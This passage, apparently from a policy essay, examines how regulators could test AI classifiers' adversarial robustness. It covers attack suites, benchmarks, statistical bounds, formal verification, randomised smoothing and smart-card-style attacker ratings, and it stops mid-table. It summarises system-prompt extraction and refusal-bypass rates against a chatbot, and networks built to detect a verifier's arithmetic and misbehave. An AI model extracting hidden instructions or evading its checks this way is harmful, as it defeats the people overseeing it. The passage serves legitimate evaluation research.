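Here z_y is the score of the correct class and z_t is the score of the wrong class the attacker is targeting, while z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. The program targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, with 100 moves for each.

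The next attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again with nine target classes, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches, keeps the changes that help, and may query the model up to 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, so each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. In the earlier example, where the authority's attack broke 270 images, the four might have broken 230, 31, 1 and 8 in turn. The variety matters because a single attack can fail badly. One published classifier's accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% under all four attacks. On another classifier, FAB broke no images, but the full set reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 18.50%.

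Croce and Hein used the same settings for all data sets, deterministic models and distance measures, and their program lowered nearly every robustness score when they re-evaluated published defences. They propose it as the minimal test for a new defence, not as the ultimate attack, and a legal minimum arguably serves a similar purpose.

Some products would need a modified version of the program, though. The DLR formula needs at least four classes, and using nine target classes requires at least ten classes in total. Some high-risk systems may have only two outcomes, such as "invite" and "reject" in software that filters job applications, so a laboratory would have to modify the method and validate it again. Croce and Hein also had to modify it for classifiers that make random choices. They averaged 20 gradient calculations for each move, left out FAB and shortened Square Attack. A standard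 would therefore have to specify several versions and a rule for choosing between them.

### RobustBench

A test also needs a fixed set of images and a fixed budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set both for a public ranking of image classifiers. The budget is 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The organisers took these budgets from the research literature, where they were meant to be small enough that no permitted change would alter what a picture shows.

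The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the submitter's figure. If a submitter does not hand over the model, the organisers mark the entry as unverified and may later remove it. A separate column shows the lowest accuracy recorded under any attack. For the leading model of 2021, AutoAttack gave 66.58%, and the lowest recorded accuracy was 66.56%.

*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, none of them published after 2024. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a large network by Bartoldson and colleagues holds first place. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces part of the ranking as it stood in March 2026. Five of the entries in that part have accuracies of 63% to 66% under attack, compared with 87% to 94% on unaltered images. These are respectable research results, but the models still mislabel about a third of the images under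 attack. A pass mark of 95% would seem natural to a buyer of safety equipment, and all five would miss it by about 30 percentage points.

The ranking excludes models that have gradients of zero, make random choices while classifying, or run an optimisation loop for each input. Croce and colleagues explain that these features often hinder standard attacks without making the model much more robust. The organisers of a ranking can refuse models they cannot test, but a market surveillance authority can do so only if legislators make testability a condition of sale. That would be reasonable in principle, since nobody would approve a shop scale that an inspector could not test with a weight. It would also exclude some good products, because randomness can improve robustness and help to produce mathematical guarantees, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge.

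AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should not do noticeably better than attacks that do, and such a result suggests that the gradients are misleading. The model that had scored 18.50% prompted this warning. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starting points instead of one, its accuracy fell to 7.40%. In a legal test, a warning could require the laboratory to examine the product individually, although the test would then no longer be fully fixed.

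Nessler and colleagues accept fixed test images for research, where the purpose is to compare methods, but not for certification. They argue that once results on a fixed set determine who may sell, nobody can rule out that information from the set has influenced training. RobustBench's test images have been public for years. A legal test could avoid this problem if the attack program, the budget and the recipe for drawing images were published in advance, and the laboratory then drew new images for each product.

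### Bounding a failure rate by sampling

A laboratory can also draw the changes at random instead of using attacks. This is one of several approaches in the draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, on which voting has closed. The laboratory first defines a probability distribution of changes, such as noise of a certain strength or a range of lighting conditions. The failure rate p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer for a randomly drawn image with a randomly drawn change. Researchers call a model with a low p probabilistically robust. Unlike robust accuracy, which depends on whether any permitted change to an image causes a wrong answer, p depends on the share of changes that do.

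The simplest test allows no failures. If the failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the statement "the failure rate is below 1%" at 95% confidence, the laboratory needs enough trials that a product with a failure rate of 1% would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

If a system passes 299 trials without a failure, the laboratory can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. The number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. The laboratory may also decide beforehand to tolerate some failures. To show a rate below 1%, it then needs 473 trials with at most one failure, or 628 with at most two.

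This calculation has most of what a metrologist would want. The result comes with a stated confidence, another laboratory can repeat the test with its own sample, and nobody needs to understand how the model works. In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and Araújo (2026) tried a related approach on two AI systems in industry, replacing a single accuracy figure with a statement of confidence that a requirement is met. They judged it feasible after interviews with AI experts, but they tested only ordinary correctness, without an attacker.

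The trials must be independent, however. Thirty noisy versions of each of ten photographs give 300 results but little evidence about how the classifier would handle an eleventh photograph. A zero-failure test can also reject good products. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would fail the 299-trial test about 78% of the time.

The draft describes a method called multi-level splitting for estimating very rare failure rates without running millions of trials. The laboratory draws random changes and keeps the 10% that bring the model closest to an error. It then draws new changes near those, keeps the worst 10% again, and repeats this until it reaches actual errors. If that takes six rounds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and a few thousand trials may be enough. According to the draft, such statistical methods are not "sound", meaning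 that they give no guarantee, unlike a proof.

### Why an attacker escapes the bound

The zero-failure calculation holds only for changes drawn from the chosen distribution, so the test can miss rare changes that cause errors, as the earlier test with random noise could. If one in 10,000 permitted changes to each image makes the classifier mislabel it, robust accuracy is 0%. The classifier would still pass the 2,995-trial test about 74% of the time if the laboratory drew the changes uniformly.

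Nessler and colleagues accept that random sampling alone cannot measure the risk of deliberate attacks, because adversarial examples usually do not come from the distribution of the intended application. They see the same problem in chatbots. A laboratory can test the answers to typical first questions, but a user who rewords a request until the chatbot complies is searching, much as an attacker does.

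ISO/IEC's draft instead classifies adversarial robustness as part of robustness within the intended domain, and covers its measurement in two sentences. The tester counts misclassifications under a fixed maximum change to the input, using methods such as PGD or the older fast gradient sign method, which takes one step. The draft does not specify the size of the change or the number of steps or restarts. Two laboratories could therefore both follow it and run attacks of very different strength. AutoAttack's fixed settings were meant to solve this problem.

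A laboratory can combine sampling with attacks by drawing images at random and attacking each one with the same program. Each image either survives or breaks, so ordinary counting statistics apply, but the resulting confidence statement covers only accuracy under that program. With 1,000 fresh images, about 626 survivors would be enough to support a claim of at least 60% accuracy at 95% confidence. The provider in the earlier example had 650 survivors. The authority could neither confirm nor refute its declaration of 60% robust accuracy, but a declaration of "at least 60% under AutoAttack at 4/255" would pass if the 1,000 images were a fresh random sample.

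### Where the pass mark would come from

Somebody still has to choose the 60% threshold. ISO/IEC's draft gives no suggested figures and leaves the choice to the organisation that carries out the assessment, which must set the threshold beforehand, taking into account the task, the context and good practice.

Nessler and colleagues want to derive the pass mark from the risk analysis. If a system handles 10,000 images a day and its users can tolerate one accidental error a day, the failure rate must stay below 0.01%, and showing this takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For attacks, the number of errors depends on how many people attack, how often they try and what they gain, none of which is a property of the model. An accuracy of 60% under attack might be harmless in a system that nobody wants to fool, while even 99% could be too low at a border gate if an impostor can choose which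 face to imitate.

A regulator could instead require a score relative to the state of the art, such as within ten points of the best published model. This standard would be achievable, since at least one model would already meet it, and it would tighten as research advanced. But a product's legality would then depend on a ranking of models tested on small photographs, or on an equivalent ranking that somebody would have to build and maintain for each type of product. Even the best published model may not be good enough for the use in question.

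Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a mark that starts from the provider's own claim:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the robustness the provider states in its technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. With a baseline of 70%, a tolerated drop of 5 points and a floor of 60%, the threshold is 65%. A provider that claims only 62% has to meet the 60% floor. The provider records all three numbers with their sources so an assessor can dispute them.

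Paul and Nandy tried their checks on two deployed systems, one of them a high-risk advisory chatbot. Of 200 attack prompts, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained advice it was supposed to refuse. Both rates were above the permitted level. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that two systems are a small sample and that the result depends on the quality of the attack prompts.

The formula is useful for detecting a product that has become worse than its documentation. It is weaker as a minimum requirement, because a provider can lower its threshold as far as the floor by claiming less. The floor therefore provides most of the protection, and a committee would again have to choose its value.

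### China's numerical pass rates

A government can also set a numerical pass mark. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, has applied to generative AI services for the public since 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of all 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subvert state power, gender discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets.

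A reference appendix describes the test. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000. People check the answers in one round and software such as keyword filters checks them in another, and at least 90% of the answers must pass in each round. The assessor also asks 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second, so a provider cannot pass by having the model refuse everything. The question banks must be updated at least once a month.

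The standard shows that a regulator can set a numerical pass rate even for a vague requirement like acceptable content. It does not derive the 90% from a risk analysis, and it has no decision rule for sampling error. A service whose true pass rate was 89% would reach 900 out of 1,000 in a single round roughly one time in six. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then test them again. If the assessor's questions came from the same bank, this would be the leak that Nessler and colleagues warn about. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, considers it unclear how far companies will follow China's generative AI standards in their rush to develop new models.

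None of these pass rates applies to adversarial attacks. For those, the standard requires providers to monitor inputs continuously, and the assessor checks that the monitoring system, the detection methods and the logs exist.

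## The case for accepting only mathematical guarantees

A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated when somebody invents a stronger attack, but a correct proof remains valid. If a verifier proves that no change of up to 4/255 gives an image a wrong label, that result holds against PGD, AutoAttack and any future attack within the same budget. If only guarantees counted, the provider in the earlier example could declare the 48% that the verifier proved, but not 60%.

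The result of a mathematical proof also depends much less on the tester's skill. A weak attack makes the product look more robust than it is, which gives the provider a reason to prefer an unskilled attacker. When proof is required, the provider has a reason to find a better verifier, because a weak one proves fewer images safe.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, showed that attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist. They picked a random alteration of an image within the budget and trained a network to mislabel that altered image, while also training it to resist attacks. They kept only the cases in which a stronger attack still found nothing, which left 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 networks.

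*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's international competition for verifiers, which included a set of 60 problems with deliberately hidden adversarial examples. SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches for such examples with PGD, found none, while the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found 45. Because the examples were hidden on purpose, this doesn't show how often PGD misses them in ordinary networks, but it does show that PGD can find no adversarial examples in networks that have them.

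### Bounds and cases

A network computes its scores in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in a common design called ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero. A verifier starts with the range that the budget allows for each pixel value, say 96 to 104 for a value of 100. It then calculates the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout these ranges, no permitted change can alter the label.

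A tiny invented network shows where this gets difficult. Its single input x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One neuron computes a = max(0, x), another computes b = max(0, −x), and the correct class leads its only rival by

lead = 1.5 − a − b

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The simplest calculation therefore allows both to be 1 at once, which gives a lead of at least −0.5, too low to prove that the label is safe. But they can't both be 1, because x can't be positive and negative at the same time. The verifier can account for this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and the lead is at least 0.5. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and the lead is again at least 0.5. These cases cover every permitted input, so the label is safe.

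Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. The verifier only has to split on neurons whose sum could be positive or negative, but each split can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce more than a billion.

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron's output with sloping lines instead of fixed limits. In the example, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x, so a + b is at most 1 and the lead is at least 0.5 without any split. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds, splits where they are still too loose, and handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

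This is the complete verification mentioned earlier, so in principle only a time limit can leave the question open.

### Results from the competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, run every tool themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2025, when the main track had 16 groups of problems, compared with 24 in 2026.

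α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. These results are encouraging for a legal test, because a laboratory could run two separately written verifiers and compare their answers.

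The 94% doesn't predict how often a provider could prove its own product safe, since the participants propose the problems and vote on which ones count. Results also varied a lot between groups of problems. On 45 problems about recognising traffic signs, with budgets of 1 to 15 steps per pixel value, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and no proofs of robustness.

### Randomised smoothing

Some networks are too large for this kind of analysis. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get around the problem by changing the product. The new product makes many copies of the input picture, adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. An attacker cannot change that label with any alteration whose ℓ2 length is below

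R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50% and about 1.96 for 97.5%.

This is because an attacker who alters the picture only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most copies keep their label. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst network consistent with p divides the pictures along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. For this network, a shift of length s lowers the probability of the winning label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is below R. The argument does not depend on the network's size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved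 that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Smoothing avoids the weakness of ordinary noise tests because the voting is part of the product, so ordinary patterns outvote a rare harmful one.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that all 100,000 noisy copies of a picture receive the same label. The true probability of that label could still be slightly below 1. If the laboratory accepts an error rate of 0.001, it takes the lowest probability that would produce a unanimous result at least once in 1,000 tries:

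p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so p ≈ 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.81

R ≈ 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.91

This is the zero-failure calculation from the previous section, used for a different purpose. If 1,000 of the copies had disagreed, the radius would have been about 1.1. A million unanimous copies would have raised the radius only to about 2.2.

A radius of 1.91 is useful for small images. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 4/255, or about 0.87, so the certificate covers every change within the provider's limit. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the same calculation gives about 6.1, which is far outside the radius.

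The certificate is a measurement with a stated error rate. For each picture, the chance that an unlucky sample produces too large a radius is at most 0.001, so a laboratory that certifies 1,000 pictures should expect at most about one false certificate. A metrologist would probably accept this error rate more readily than the unknown bias of an attack, because the laboratory chooses the rate beforehand and can lower it. The certificate is still weaker than a proof that covers every case, and Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracies.

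The product sold also has to run the vote every time somebody uses it, because a certificate for the voting system doesn't cover the bare network. For small pictures the computing seems manageable. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certificates computed on cheap hardware, with 100,000 samples on a Jetson Orin Nano and 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi 4. Certificates computed during use are also informative about pictures that have already been manipulated. If such a picture has a certified radius of 1.9 and the attacker's change was smaller than that, the original picture would have received the same label.

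### Certified and attacked accuracy at the same budget

Ladner and colleagues report results for six seven-layer networks trained to be easy to verify. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image to check 10,000 test images for each network. The table shows three of the networks, with perturbation limits measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Images and budget | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Out of time | Highest possible robust accuracy |
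|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column adds the images the verifier proved safe to those on which it ran out of time. Robust accuracy cannot be higher than this total, because the network fails on all the other images. At 8/255, the verifier therefore determines robust accuracy to within 1.34 percentage points, which no attack can do on its own.

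RobustBench's leading model of 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, almost twice the certified network's 35.49% in the table. The certified network's robust accuracy cannot exceed 36.83%, so the difficulty of proving it safe explains little of the gap. Training it for easy verification evidently made it weaker. The RobustBench model may be much more robust, but its score is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

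Lipschitz-based methods have probably exceeded the 35.49%, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this budget. These methods limit how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes, which makes a certificate easy to calculate.

On the larger photographs of ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and accuracy without attack was 67%. Within a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and accuracy without attack fell to 44%. Others have since improved on these results. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method beats earlier ones on ImageNet, except those that use diffusion models (a type of image generator), and runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based methods.

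### The ISO/IEC standard and aviation

A standard for such proofs already exists. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. The ISO/IEC committee prepared it with the European committee JTC 21.

The standard describes four properties a developer may want to check. Stability is how far the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is how much it varies. Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. Reachability concerns the states an AI agent can get into. A classifier's adversarial robustness is mostly a question of stability. To check stability, the standard requires the tester to state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. Two networks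 may be compared only if they perform the same task on the same range of inputs and the criterion is used to prove the same objective.

These are sensible requirements for the quantity being measured, but the standard deals with methodology, so an authority would still need to set the perturbation budget and the pass mark.

ISO/IEC also distinguish between local and global guarantees. A local guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of one test image, for example every rotation of a car photograph by up to 5 degrees. A certified accuracy of 48% on 1,000 test images is therefore only an estimate for future images, although ordinary statistics can quantify the sampling error. A global guarantee holds for all possible inputs. It is easier to formulate when each input variable has a meaning, as in aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

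One of the competition's problem sets comes from such a system, ACAS Xu. It has 45 networks that advise pilots which way to turn, each with 300 neurons and five inputs describing the state of the aircraft. When researchers first checked these networks, problems took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 properties and found inputs that violated the other 47.

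Aviation regulators accept proofs as evidence but do not insist on them. Since 2011, a formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for conventional aircraft software, has let developers replace some tests with proofs if they can justify that their method never declares a false property true. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace published a joint report in 2023 on using formal methods for the "learning assurance" of neural networks. Collins also gave the competition three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. In its description of them, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Collins writes that safety-critical products need high-assurance verification methods to win approval from certification authorities. These examples support using proofs in small, critical systems, but they are not a precedent for accepting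 only proofs.

### Small networks, small budgets and lower accuracy

One objection is that most products are too large to verify, but verifiers have improved a lot since 2019. That year, Cohen and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown exact methods to work beyond about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual neurons). In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some allowed changes to only a single pixel.

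Newer designs remain difficult to verify. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network common in current products, are cut-down versions with two or three layers and a budget of 1/255. The language problems use networks with about 4,000 parameters that sort sentences into two classes. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a range of those numbers. The proof does not cover the larger model, so an attacker may find a rewording that produces numbers outside that range.

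Budgets are often tiny as well. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses a seven-layer network and the same budgets for colour images as the table above, so these are normal conditions for this research. Such distances may not correspond to real attacks, but that is a separate problem, and attack tests have it too.

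Computing time is a weaker objection. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time, and those alone used about 35 days of computing. The machines are also expensive. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a cluster in which each machine has four Nvidia H100 processors. But a legal test with 1,000 images and the same time limit would take at most 12 days on a comparable machine, and most companies could afford that for a high-risk product.

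The loss of accuracy is harder to answer. The certified network for 8/255 mislabels 43% of ordinary pictures, whereas the five RobustBench entries mentioned earlier mislabel 6% to 13%. If the law accepted only proofs, the manufacturer of a large network that no verifier could handle would have to declare a robust accuracy of 0%. A buyer who compared declarations would then choose the certified network, which could well be worse both with and without an attacker. Supporters can reply that researchers have broken many defences that looked strong at first, so nobody knows how robust the large network is. That justifies distrusting its score, but not treating the score as zero.

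### Errors in verifiers

A guarantee also depends on the program that produced it. Zhou and colleagues used their hidden examples to find bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They also note that in the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer set. No participant could find a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

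A similar problem may have occurred in 2026, when a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. It may have made a real advance, but it came tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. An authority could not easily tell whether its proofs were correct. Even NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect.

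The best remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Some verifiers do this, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. A second laboratory could then check the provider's proof without repeating the search.

### Arithmetic in the deployed product

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in the product. Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The 64-bit format gives 1. The order of additions can also change the result, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order.

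In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find concrete cases in which two verifiers were wrong. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) say in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this attack works only if the verifier and the product use different precision. Going further, they added a neuron to a network that reads handwritten digits. The neuron computes a sum like the one above, and its output shows which kind of arithmetic the machine uses. The network gives wrong answers when the machine uses the chosen kind. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

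Another version's behavior depended on the order in which numbers were added. With the same software on a graphics processor, it scored 0.11% when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on these networks, and all eight missed the precision trick and the hardest of the three ordering tricks.

In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when two classes have almost equal scores, so a laboratory could require the correct class to win by more than the largest possible rounding error. But a conformity test also has to work against dishonest providers, who could build a network that detects the verifier's arithmetic and behaves differently under it. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly contained software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test.

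Attacks have an advantage here because a laboratory can run them on the actual product, but borderline cases remain. To decide whether a counterexample was valid, the competition's organisers had to settle on one version of the software that runs the networks, and they acknowledge that another version could give a different verdict for inputs very close to the boundary.

Szász and colleagues describe conditions under which a proof would hold for the product itself, though they do not offer a finished solution. The product must always perform its additions in the same order, and the verifier must follow that order with the same precision and rounding. Fixed-point arithmetic, which limits the rounding error, is another option. A certificate would then have to state the hardware, the software version and the number of pictures processed at once, just as anyone giving a precise length for a steel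 bar has to give the temperature. If the provider changed any of these, it would need a new proof.

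## The case for rating products by the attacker they withstand

Certifiers of smart cards, biometric readers and safes have dealt with intelligent attackers for decades, mostly without mathematical proofs. They assume that someone with enough time, skill and equipment will get in, and they rate a product by how much of each the attack takes. An insurer can use a safe's grade to decide how much cash to cover, even though a well-equipped gang could still open the safe.

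This kind of rating arguably suits the AI Act better than a perturbation budget does. Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties, with solutions appropriate to the risks, and a scale of attackers would let a regulator specify which attackers a product must withstand at each level of risk. Recruitment software might have to resist an applicant with a downloaded tool and a weekend to spend, while face recognition in a prison might have to resist a team with six months and €100,000. Neither attacker has any reason to keep every pixel change within 4/255, and either may find it easier to use a sticker or a mask, or to bribe someone.

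The rating also applies to the whole system, which is what the Act regulates. Square Attack, for example, may need up to 5,000 queries per image. If the provider locks an account after ten suspicious uploads, that attack becomes much harder, although the model's robust accuracy hasn't changed.

### Proposals for AI

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has studied whether existing certification schemes could cover AI. *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2024) described the study's method, which includes levels of attack potential, the score smart card certifiers use for an attacker's effort. One of the study's cases is a clinic's software for detecting osteoporosis on X-rays. *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025) called the results encouraging but stressed that this was a feasibility study and not a full scheme. The missing pieces included evaluation standards for machine learning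 and AI-specific additions to the EU's certification scheme.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is developing audit criteria, methods and tools for AI and hopes to turn them into standards, according to the BSI's von Twickel (2023). This leaves open whether the agency would rate attackers.

Other proposals build directly on the Common Criteria, the international standards for evaluating IT security. ISO project 26160, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, would add AI-specific requirements and notes for evaluators, and a working group has prepared a draft. The 2026 programme of the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) lists a proposal from the French national agency ANSSI and the company Serma for evaluating products that contain AI. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) announces another, for evaluating the cybersecurity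 of AI systems.

None of these is a working certification scheme, so the evidence for the approach has to come from products that already use it.

### How a smart card gets its score

The EUCC, the EU's scheme for certifying IT products under the Cybersecurity Act, applies the Common Criteria. Its regulation uses five levels of vulnerability assessment, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the highest level, a product must withstand attackers with "high" attack potential.

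ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) explains the calculation. The laboratory scores an attack on the time it takes, the expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it needs, and the number of cards it uses up. It scores each factor twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another card with written instructions, and adds up the points. A card resists "high" attackers only if no working attack scores below 31. If the lowest-scoring attack gets 25 to 30 points, the card resists only "moderate" attackers, and if that attack gets fewer than 16, the card receives no rating.

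Scores from different scales are not comparable. On the general Common Criteria scale in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), an attack that scores 25 points is already beyond "high".

Parts of the smart card scale are concrete. Equipment counts as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure, while an expert can implement an attack from a newly published paper. Information about the product scores from 0 points if it is public to 9 if only a few individuals have it.

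The rules for giving testers inside help could be particularly useful for AI. To save time, laboratories may work with "open samples", on which they can run their own test software and bypass some of the protections. They then add as many as 9 points, depending on how hard it would be for a real attacker to obtain such a sample. An AI laboratory could similarly run white-box attacks and add points for the effort of stealing the model's parameters. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) rates attacks on vehicle cameras in a similar way, basing the knowledge score on whether the attack is white-box, grey-box or black-box.

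Much of the total is still an estimate. ENISA expects testing of a new chip at the highest level to take about three person-months. An evaluator who has recovered a few bytes of a key may estimate how long the rest would take instead of recovering it. The manufacturer can contest the points, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides.

A worked example by Slegers, a certification specialist, gives ranges for several factors. The lowest values add up to 24 points and the highest finite ones to 45, so the same attack could score well below the limit of 31 or well above it.

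### New attacks and old certificates

A laboratory can only score the attacks it thinks of, so ENISA's document includes a catalogue of attacks, from cutting wires inside the chip to measuring its power consumption. Chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies compiled it together. Evaluators must consider every attack in the catalogue but don't have to carry them all out, and ENISA encourages them to look for new ones.

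The published catalogue contains only outlines, and certification bodies provide the details. A harmonised standard for AI probably couldn't keep its details confidential in this way, given the Court of Justice's ruling on public access.

The scoring method has changed little. Slides from CARDIS (2012), a smart card research conference, list the same factors, including open samples. Formal revisions take time. The first version of ENISA's document dates from October 2022, and the Commission adopted a revised version in January 2024.

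An attack can also become easier even if the card doesn't change. When a laboratory invents a new type of attack, the time and skill that went into developing it count towards the score. The certification body sets a date after which they no longer count, because by then other attackers don't have to repeat the work.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes the same effect for cars. Its example scale gives 17 points to an attack that takes up to six months and 4 to one that takes up to a month. If publication moves an attack from the first time range to the second, its score falls by 13 points. The middle categories on that scale are only 5 and 6 points wide, so the attack can go directly from "low" to "high" feasibility.

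An EUCC certificate is normally valid for at most five years. If somebody discovers a vulnerability during that time, the certificate holder must analyse its impact and report to the certification body. The analysis can include recalculating the attack potential. The manufacturer may be able to fix the product and keep the certificate. Otherwise, the certification body can suspend or withdraw it. An AI certificate would need similar rules, which a fixed pass mark for accuracy under attack doesn't include.

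### EUCLEAK

In 2024, NinjaLab, a security research company, published an attack called EUCLEAK on security chips made by Infineon. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab had found that the time taken by one step in creating a digital signature depended on secret data. An attacker who has a device containing one of these chips can record its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes and work out the secret key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, which the attacker could then clone.

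The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and almost 30 certificate maintenances. The evaluations were at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, according to a passage from Roche's paper quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *YubiKey Side Channel Attack* (2024).

The points below are a rough, unofficial estimate of the attack's score on ENISA's table. They are based on NinjaLab's description and on the assumptions that the research took more than a month and the equipment cost between €10,000 and €200,000.

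| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | more than a month: 5 | less than a day: 3 |
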